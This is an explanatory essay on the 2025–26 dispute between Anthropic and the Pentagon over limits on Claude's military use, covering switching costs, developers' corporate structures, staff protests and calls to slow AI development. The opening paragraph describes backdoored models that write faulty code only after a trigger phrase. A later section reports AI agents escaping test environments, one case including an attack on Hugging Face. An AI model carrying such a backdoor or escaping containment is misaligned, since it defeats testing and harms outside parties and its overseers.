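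A model whose weights don't change can still have a flaw that was there from the start. In his memo, Michael also called Claude a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors, and no one can confirm or rule that out by reading the weights. Testers instead give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with human ones. But a model that had learned to write faulty code only after seeing a certain phrase would pass every test that left the phrase out. Nothing in the court record suggests that Claude has such a flaw. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other AI model, so replacing it with ChatGPT or Grok would not reduce the risk.

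Refusals are easier to find but can be difficult to fix. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem. The court saw no sign of malice or customer dissatisfaction, but the agency still needed the company's help. On a classified network, operators can try rewording their instructions, but if a refusal comes from the model's training, they may have to wait for a new version.

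The developer's strongest leverage over the government is therefore its control over access to newer models. A frozen copy of Claude would keep working for years, but it would lack information about newly discovered software flaws, and adversaries would be using better models. Michael told reporters that the leading model changes every month, maybe every week. The court also noted news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, around April 2026. The Pentagon, which includes the agency, had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk the month before.

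### The cost of switching

The expense and disruption of changing suppliers is known as switching cost. Installing a new model is quick, and a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was simple. It takes longer to reconnect everything built around the old model, get security approval and find out where the new one makes mistakes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a military command has 40 workflows that depend on one model. A workflow might be a daily summary of intercepted messages or a tool for checking supply orders. If each takes one team three weeks to retest and five teams share the work, retesting takes 40 × 3 ÷ 5 = 24 weeks, or 168 days, leaving 12 days before a 180-day deadline. With four teams, it would take 30 weeks and miss the deadline by 30 days. Even five teams would miss it if the first test started 30 days late. These estimates assume that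 every workflow passes and that approvals arrive immediately.

On 5 March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer set a 180-day deadline for moving away from Anthropic's products, which gave the department until 1 September. Stanley said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to begin replacing the Anthropic products in use in the Iran war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved, and that Maven had switched "months ago". A month later Sankar said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact, as Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*.

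The Pentagon missed its deadline by only weeks, which weakens the view that Claude had become almost impossible to remove. The short delay is still consistent with Toh and Mullins's account of a difficult removal, since Palantir had designed its platform to work with different models, and other systems probably needed more rebuilding. The claim of "no operational impact" is harder to accept, because Sankar's company sells the ability to switch models and Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic. Neither has published error rates from before and after the change, or the hours it took. Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. That may be true, but if they were comparing new models with a Claude version installed months earlier, the differences reflect the models' ages as much as their suppliers.

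Some of the problems caused by replacing a model may not be visible in the short run. People who have used one model for months know which answers to double-check. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

Other suppliers had to switch as well. Microsoft (2026) told the court that it had built Anthropic's technology into products it sold to the Pentagon. The military had given itself six months to switch, but the designation took effect immediately for contractors, who would have to search their products for Claude, redesign some of them, buy substitutes and perhaps renegotiate contracts. Microsoft had reason to stress the difficulty, because it was Anthropic's business partner and was asking for a delay. Its brief did not estimate the cost in dollars.

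Goodwin and Salem (2026) write in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, that nobody can reliably identify software written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That makes it nearly impossible for a contractor to certify that its products contain nothing made with Anthropic's technology. The code's origin matters less for military operations, because finished code usually runs without the model that wrote it.

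### Automation and public accountability

Goodwin and Salem are more concerned about who makes decisions once AI handles a process from beginning to end. When an agency automates a process, they argue, the way it configures the AI system becomes the real policy. Officials set that configuration in a contract, usually without the public notice and comment that a new regulation requires. Career civil servants also no longer take part in the process, so they lose the chance to notice something unlawful and tell Congress. Goodwin and Salem want Congress to bar contractors from supplying AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, or to require the Pentagon to certify that it isn't using AI for either purpose. In the longer run, they want the civil service to build its own AI tools.

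Part of this argument applies poorly to the military. US law already exempts military functions from notice-and-comment requirements, so AI contracts are not displacing public rulemaking about air strikes. Goodwin and Salem also write that Anthropic's resolve, rather than law or oversight, prevented the Pentagon from using Claude in autonomous weapons. But Anthropic could neither see nor stop the military's use of Claude, and Kahn's account suggests that Claude was not connected to weapons. Sankar denies that AI chooses targets. He describes targeting as a process in which planning 1,000 strikes for one day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours.

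If Sankar's numbers are right, they support the more persuasive half of the argument. Any one of 50 planners might recognise a school on the target list or question an order. A single planner with four hours has less time to check each strike and no colleague to disagree. People can stay formally in charge of every decision even though far fewer of them understand it.

Toh and Ayoub report that the newer defence technology companies are growing quickly but are still small beside the traditional contractors. In fiscal 2025 Palantir took in $903 million and Anduril $912 million from defence contracts, against $76 billion for Lockheed Martin. Palantir's defence revenue typically rose by 54 per cent a year between 2016 and 2025, and Anduril's by 143 per cent. Smaller companies often build on the larger ones. Saildrone, which makes unmanned boats, and Shield AI, which makes software for drones,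 both rely on Palantir for key components, so Palantir can benefit even when a competitor wins the contract.

The Pentagon has limited means of checking whether the prices it pays are fair. A 1962 law requires contractors to certify their costs when there is too little competition to keep prices down, but it exempts commercial products, and the Pentagon has applied that exemption to Maven licences. Opponents of the certification rules say the paperwork delays contracts and keeps new companies out, and the Pentagon says market competition can control prices. The Pentagon's argument is reasonable for language models, where three or four companies compete, but much less convincing for Maven. No civilian customer buys software for choosing air strikes, so the Pentagon has nothing to compare the price with.

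Testing is a weak point as well. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, reviewed forms on which suppliers described how they met its principles for responsible AI. Some suppliers left out basic details of how their algorithms worked, and the unit concluded that the Pentagon was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has since halved the staff of the office that oversees tests of major weapons. That office covers 268 weapon systems, not chatbots, so the cut matters most where AI is part of a weapon.

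Stanley defended licensing software against critics who want the government to own more of it. At a cybersecurity conference in September, Defense One reports, he said that under a licence the supplier takes care of development and the Pentagon can keep improving how it uses the product. He considers keeping the old methods the riskiest choice. Licensing does make sense for models that go out of date within months. Maven would be harder to replace, because the military is moving its data and daily routines onto it and would have to move them again to change suppliers.

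## Why a developer's aims can differ from the state's

Depending on a supplier is less risky when the supplier wants what the buyer wants. Lockheed Martin argues with the Pentagon about prices and delays, but it has no reason to want the Pentagon to buy fewer fighter aircraft. A frontier AI developer may want things its government doesn't, because of its legal purpose, its other customers, its staff or the mistakes its engineers have seen its models make.

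### Mission and legal form

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. They can make profits for stockholders, but their directors must also weigh other people's interests. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth, so its directors would have breached their duty to stockholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's directors could have taken that into account.

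Anthropic states in its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its public share sale, that its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI's arrangements appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement that let the company restructure.

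| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | To ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity | To develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run |
| Who chooses the directors | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | A trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority; the founders control 50.1 per cent of the vote for the others |
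| What directors weigh | Stockholders, affected people and the mission, but only the mission on safety and security | Stockholders, affected people and the mission |

Neither purpose mentions the United States. If a contract would help the US military but the directors believe it would harm people in another country, they have a duty to consider those people too. The directors of a conventional defence contractor have no such duty.

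OpenAI negotiated its special rule for safety and security issues with two states. Delaware News (2025) reports that Delaware's attorney general wanted to stop investors' financial interests from diluting the safety mission. It is unclear how much of OpenAI's government work the rule covers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, notes that OpenAI has not published its interpretation. If a contract for classified military use counts as a safety issue, directors are not allowed to consider the revenue from it. The group has asked OpenAI to disclose whether its safety committee reviewed the Pentagon contract.

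The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the company must publish under the agreement with California, could cause a sharper conflict. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, with no exception for foreign projects. A government that wanted the technology built in the United States would presumably object if OpenAI started helping a French laboratory, for example.

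These duties are hard to enforce. The Fletcher School explains that the board of a public benefit corporation decides how to weigh the competing interests. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue over that balance, so customers such as the Pentagon cannot. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

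Legal form is also a poor guide to what a company will do. OpenAI, which has a mission and a safety committee, agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, while Google, owned by an ordinary corporation, walked away from a military contract in 2018. Public benefit status probably serves mainly to protect directors who turn down profitable work from angry stockholders. At Anthropic, the founders' views matter more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

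### How much the Pentagon's money matters

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $67.2 billion a year, and $100 million is about 0.15 per cent of that.

The Pentagon was a more important customer to Anthropic when it signed the contract. Anthropic put its annualised revenue at more than $5 billion in August 2025, so $100 million was then close to 2 per cent of the total. Commercial sales grew so quickly that the contract became a trivial share of revenue in about a year.

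A traditional contractor depends far more on government sales than an AI developer does. Lockheed Martin's annual report for 2024 attributed 73 per cent of its $71 billion in sales to the US government, including 65 per cent to the Pentagon, so the company would lose most of its business if the Pentagon stopped buying. Palantir falls in between, with governments supplying about 55 per cent of its 2024 revenue.

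The figure for Anthropic is rough, because it leaves out other agencies and some sales through partners such as Palantir. But even if government work brought in ten times as much, it would be only 1.5 per cent of revenue.

Anthropic's spending commitments also push it towards commercial customers. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company's filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. The whole Pentagon agreement would cover about 0.05 per cent of that. When military users and a large software company want different improvements to the next model, Anthropic will usually have a stronger commercial reason to favour the software company.

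The government can still hurt a developer that doesn't need its money. Anthropic told investors that government attitudes might damage its relations with customers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). The newspaper adds that companies routinely warn about policy changes. But the risk is easy to see here, because many of Anthropic's customers also sell to the government and may drop a supplier that officials dislike.

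### Investors and customers abroad

Developers need more capital than American investors have provided. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the OpenAI Foundation would own about a quarter of the business, with Microsoft, the Japanese company SoftBank and employees among the other owners. The Fletcher School reports that SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment in December 2025. Anthropic has taken money from Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and MGX, an investment company in Abu Dhabi.

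Foreign shareholders get little formal control, because the foundation, the trust and the founders hold the important votes. They have more influence when a company needs to raise billions of dollars. In 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers for a block of its shares on national security grounds. In July 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a memo obtained by Wired that the company would seek investment from the Gulf after all. Amodei conceded that this would probably enrich dictators, but thought it would be hard to stay at the frontier without the money. The US government was less troubled, and President Trump had visited the region that May and backed plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

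Foreign customers give companies a reason to keep some distance from American intelligence agencies. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, leaked documents showing how the agency collected data from American technology companies. Later that year, US prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, partly because foreign customers would not trust an American cloud company that gave the US government whatever it asked for. Microsoft won on appeal in 2016, but in 2018 Congress changed the law so that such warrants cover data held abroad. An AI developer that sells to foreign banks and ministries has the same commercial interest in keeping its customers' trust.

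A developer is sometimes stricter about foreign business than its government. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based, although US law did not require it. Amodei later said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue, which is probably more than the Pentagon agreement could ever have paid. He also wants tight controls on AI chip exports, whereas Trump decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China.

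### Project Maven and the Google protest

A developer's employees have leverage because the most valuable of them can easily find other jobs. The best-known example is Google's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage.

Google joined in September 2017 as a subcontractor and supplied software that helped identify objects, such as vehicles, in the video. Few employees knew about the work until early 2018, and Gizmodo made it public that March. Google said the software flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses only. Many employees were unconvinced, because identifying a vehicle in a video could help someone else bomb it.

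In April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel the project and promise that the company would never build warfare technology. About 4,000 employees eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019.

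The signatories were less than 5 per cent of a workforce of about 85,000. They succeeded partly because the contract was small. According to internal emails that reporters obtained, it was initially worth $15 million and might grow to $250 million a year. Even that would have been less than 0.2 per cent of the 2018 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and losing a few dozen leading AI researchers could easily have cost the company more.

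Officials resented the decision. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. Google had opened an AI research centre in Beijing in December 2017, so the Pentagon saw the company as helping a rival while refusing to help its own country. Google denied working with the Chinese military.

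Pichai published a set of AI principles on 7 June 2018. Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, for surveillance that violated international norms, or for anything else likely to cause overall harm. But Pichai said the company would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue. The employees had asked for much more. The principles might not even have ruled out Maven, since Google had never accepted that its software was part of a weapon.

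In October 2018, Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some required certifications. Over the next few years, it went back to military work. In 2022 it became one of four companies to share a later Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and on 4 February 2025 it removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, justified the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security. The revised principles call for human oversight and respect for international law but do not list forbidden uses.

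In May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 per cent of its workforce, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, Time reported. Objections from a similar proportion of Google's staff had been enough to make it withdraw from Maven in 2018, but this time it kept the contracts. In April 2024, it had fired about 50 people after protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Managers seem to have decided that most objectors would stay and that the business was worth the trouble. By 2024, military customers were also worth far more to Google than Maven had been.

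### What AI professionals and firms told researchers

Several surveys after the Maven protest found that AI engineers were less uniformly hostile to the military than the protest had suggested.

Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page asked 160 AI professionals in the United States how they felt about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, in a survey published in 2020 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Roughly three-quarters were positive or neutral, and respondents were more willing to help when a project had a humanitarian purpose. The margin of error would be about eight percentage points even if the sample were perfectly random.

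In a 2019 survey published in 2021, Baobao Zhang and colleagues questioned 524 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine learning conferences. The researchers had little trust in national militaries to manage AI in the public interest. Asked about their peers' work, 58 per cent strongly opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 per cent for military surveillance and 6 per cent for military logistics. Only 17 per cent of the researchers contacted replied, and those with strong views about military AI may have been more likely to do so.

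Bowne surveyed the companies instead, and found that the Pentagon attracted them as a customer despite its contracting process. The firms varied in size and in their experience with defence. The survey also asked business leaders whether they trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically, whether they were comfortable with lethal uses of their technology, and whether defence contracts might harm their business or image. Bowne served in the US armed forces and worked on a joint Air Force and MIT programme while doing the research, which may have influenced who agreed to talk to him. Executives who decide whether to take a contract may also see it differently from the engineers who carry it out.

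Most people in the field did not object to all military work, but a large share objected to helping machines kill. A 2022 study from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the Pentagon, also found that software engineers at large technology companies were comfortable with many military uses of AI but more divided over lethal force. If these findings are right, a general survey question about "working with the military" will miss most of the disagreement.

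The researchers in all four studies gathered their answers before frontier models reached classified networks, and many people now at the labs joined later. The newer evidence consists mostly of letters and resignations. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon, saying that domestic surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a July 2026 letter from 1,134 staff at AI developers as one of several earlier calls for common limits. Letters show how many people signed, but not how many disagreed with them or didn't care, so they can't replace a survey.

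Developers pay attention to what recruits want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes telling new employees to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says rivals usually become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. This is an employer's flattering account of its own influence, but it describes a real way for researchers to affect policy at a company they never joined.

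### Judging what a model does reliably

A developer may refuse a request because it has seen the model fail in its own tests and in commercial use, and doesn't think the model is good enough for the job. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons, whereas its other limit, on mass domestic surveillance, was mainly about rights.

A developer and the state may agree on a model's error rate and still disagree about whether to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 1,000 targets a model wrongly identifies 10 and tired human analysts wrongly identify 20. An officer could reasonably conclude that using the model would save lives. An engineer might worry that the error rate would jump when the enemy changed its camouflage, or that the model's 10 mistakes would all involve the same kind of school bus. Human analysts are less likely to all make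 the same mistake.

The risks also fall on different people. If a model fails in combat, the developer may lose non-military customers. If the developer withholds the model and an enemy gains an advantage, soldiers and civilians suffer. So the developer has a reason to be more cautious than the military, even when its technical judgement is sound.

Some evidence suggests that developers act on their doubts. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, and that its requests for information had caused other delays. Constantin reports that OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from its test environment. Such delays would also have held up any military customer waiting for a better model.

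A developer's judgement can be badly wrong. Not For Private Gain describes how OpenAI's models, during testing in mid-2026, broke out of an isolated environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part. On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop the tests. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. It misjudged those models despite having far better access to them than any government did. The Pentagon therefore has good reason to listen to a developer's warnings, but also to want its own tests before it accepts the developer's assurances.

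### Companies that want defence work

Developers have also sought military business. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy in January 2024, and that December it announced a partnership with Anduril to improve defences against drones. Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies in November 2024. In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels, including Meta's technology chief and OpenAI's product chief.

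Developers take on defense work partly for the money, although the revenue figures suggest they have other reasons too. A Pentagon contract also helps persuade cautious customers, such as banks, that a product is secure, and it gives a company contacts in Washington. Some executives plainly believe in the work. Amodei has repeatedly argued that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves, and his company, Anthropic, put its model on classified networks before its competitors did.

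A company's enthusiasm can create problems for the state as well. A supplier that badly wants a contract may play down its model's weaknesses, and an executive may sincerely believe that only AI can keep the country safe. Officials who worry only about reluctant developers are likely to miss these problems.

### Staying ahead and slowing down

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals to slow or limit AI development. Amodei presented the Anthropic essay as a sequel to a September call for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

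Amodei rejects a complete stop, which he thinks would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He instead proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and controls on the overall pace of the frontier. According to a passage of the essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment.

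Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they accept that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems, but they also weigh commercial and human considerations. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. If building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, required giving up human control over the future, Altman and Brockman would rather never build it. Constantin notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

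The US government's stated aims put more weight on speed. An executive order of January 2025 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." In January 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth told the Pentagon that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't fully do what people intend. He also wanted the military to be able to use new models within 30 days of their public release, which is shorter than Anthropic's delay to a single training run.

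Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a six-week delay in pretraining delayed release equally, Anthropic would lose between 12 and 23 per cent of such a lead. The United States might lose none of it, because OpenAI or Google could release a better model in the meantime. But an agreement that slowed every American developer would shorten the country's lead unless China slowed down too. Proposals to slow development therefore conflict most with official aims if they lead to such an agreement.

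This also explains why a company might want common rules while racing under the existing ones. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company would lose to rivals if it failed. A month later, Amodei proposed legal speed limits on that process. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic thinks the race is dangerous but expects to lose if it is the only company to drop out. Rules that bind everyone would also protect its position as one of the leaders, so self-interest and concern for safety are both reasons to support them, and it's hard to tell how much each contributes.

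Some critics think Amodei concedes too much to the race with China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. If that failed and China was determined to race, Lifland thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. On this view, a government that cares about national security should want to slow down, and the disagreement is over what makes a country safe.

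### Which objectives belong to the state

"The state's objectives" can mean the Constitution and laws passed by Congress, or what the current administration wants. Companies can disagree with one while following the other, and the administration's aims can change quickly.

In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to order developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. A developer that had built its reporting systems around the old policy was now more cautious than the government required, even though its views had not changed. The Trump administration's position later changed too. By late 2026 it had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended steps similar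 to his proposal for evaluators inside companies.

Laws last longer and carry more democratic authority than a defence secretary's memo or a company's mission statement. Microsoft supported the law Congress passed to settle the company's dispute over the Dublin emails, and the case ended. But many of the rules for military AI are not laws. For example, the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which the Biden administration revised in 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A defence secretary can rewrite that directive without asking Congress.

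## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government can change a directive on its own, but it needs the supplier's agreement to change a contract. In the winter of 2025–26 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. The government put its emails and internal memos on the public court docket, so outsiders can follow this negotiation much more closely than most defence contract negotiations.

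### Two limits and a new clause

Anthropic's usage policy for the military had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In its appeals ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit wrote that autonomous warfare could mean Claude identifying an object as a military target, deciding that the rules for attacking it applied, and launching the weapon, all without a human decision.

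The Pentagon accepted these limits for about two years. During that time it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and signed the July 2025 agreement. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches.

That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic it would have to drop every restriction and accept an all-lawful-uses clause, which would let the military, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

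Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 then required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. The requirement appeared under a heading that contrasted "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The memo also told the Pentagon to adopt new models faster. Anthropic had been negotiating over one deployment, but any concession to it would now be an exception to the secretary's policy, and other developers could ask for the same.

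### Why Anthropic refused

Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December 2025 until early March 2026. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them and that a mistake could have grave consequences. In an email of 15 January, he wrote that his proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail, not from second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running its operations.

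The court's order gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how far Claude fell short of the reliability a weapon would need, or how soon a later version might reach it.

Amodei argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". For example, American agencies can lawfully buy people's location records from data brokers. Analysts never had time to go through such records for millions of people, but a model could do it. An all-lawful-uses clause would therefore allow surveillance that Congress had never specifically debated. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

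Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits. The offer weakens the idea that Anthropic was trying to trap the military into accepting its terms. Even with that help, switching would be disruptive, because by March the military was using Claude in the war with Iran.

Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies, and on 12 February he discussed the same subject with *The New York Times*. Press reports quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars." In their emails, Amodei and Michael both complained about the "noise".

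### The ultimatum

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government has not disputed her account of the meeting. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. According to Heck, he said nothing about Claude being unsafe or insecure.

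Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the limits.

One threat implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to use, and the other that the military needed it. These positions are not quite contradictory, because the Pentagon could have valued Claude highly and still found Anthropic's terms intolerable. But using the Defense Production Act would have left the military relying on future models from a company it was forcing to cooperate, and an official who truly expected sabotage would be unlikely to have suggested that.

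Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but that the company could not "in good conscience" give Hegseth the access he wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. He called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this meant that a firm that supplied food to an army base could not use Claude for its accounts.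 Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this boycott, but Hegseth never withdrew it.

Civilian agencies acted quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and on Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it. Within a week, the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models, and the agency that maintains nuclear weapons had ordered the company to stop work.

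### The designation and the removal order

The Pentagon documented its formal reasons after the announcement. Michael signed a four-page memo on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post, and on 3 March Hegseth signed the determination that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. The only supporting document that predated the announcement was a vendor's background report of 26 February, which contained no evidence of the risks Michael described.

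Anthropic learned of the designation by letter on 4 March. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

The 180-day removal order followed on 5 March. It covered all military systems and networks, the lists from which military offices buy technology, and every contract with a defence company. (The appeals court dates the order to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).)

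### The Pentagon's reasons

Michael wrote that Anthropic, by insisting on terms stricter than the law, was seeking "an operational veto". This is his most serious reason. The president and Congress answer to voters for how the country fights, while Amodei doesn't. If a lawful order depends on a supplier's permission, a private company has taken over part of a decision that belongs to elected officials.

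He also wrote that Anthropic wanted an approval role in the chain of decisions. He later explained that its leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, described the same conversation as an offer by Anthropic to allow exceptions. Both descriptions are fair. Anthropic was being more flexible than its written policy, but an exception that requires a call is of little use in an emergency such as an incoming missile, when an officer might not have time to call and wait for an answer.

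Michael's memo also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude. In a declaration on 17 March, he said this was reasonably likely to happen before or during a military operation. A further declaration a week later omitted that claim and discussed only the danger of future updates.

The last reason was lost trust. On 3 January, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive later asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive overseas operation. News reports that Anthropic filed in court identified the operation as the Maduro raid and the contractor as Palantir. Michael wrote that the question raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. A military planner would have good reason to worry if a supplier seemed to have second thoughts about a mission.

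The evidence for that worry is weak, though. The government's records do not show whether the executive was asking about Claude's abilities, the law or the morality of the raid. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use of Claude, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to it.

Michael also wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". That statement was one of Anthropic's best pieces of evidence in the California case, since the First Amendment protects public criticism of the government.

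### Talks and Mythos

Negotiations continued after the designation. On 2 March, Michael called Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat to national security, but on the morning of 4 March he sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

That same day, a memo from Amodei to his staff became public. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Amodei dismissed that agreement's safeguards as "safety theater". Government lawyers later cited the memo as a reason for distrust, but it cannot have influenced the designation, which Hegseth had signed the day before.

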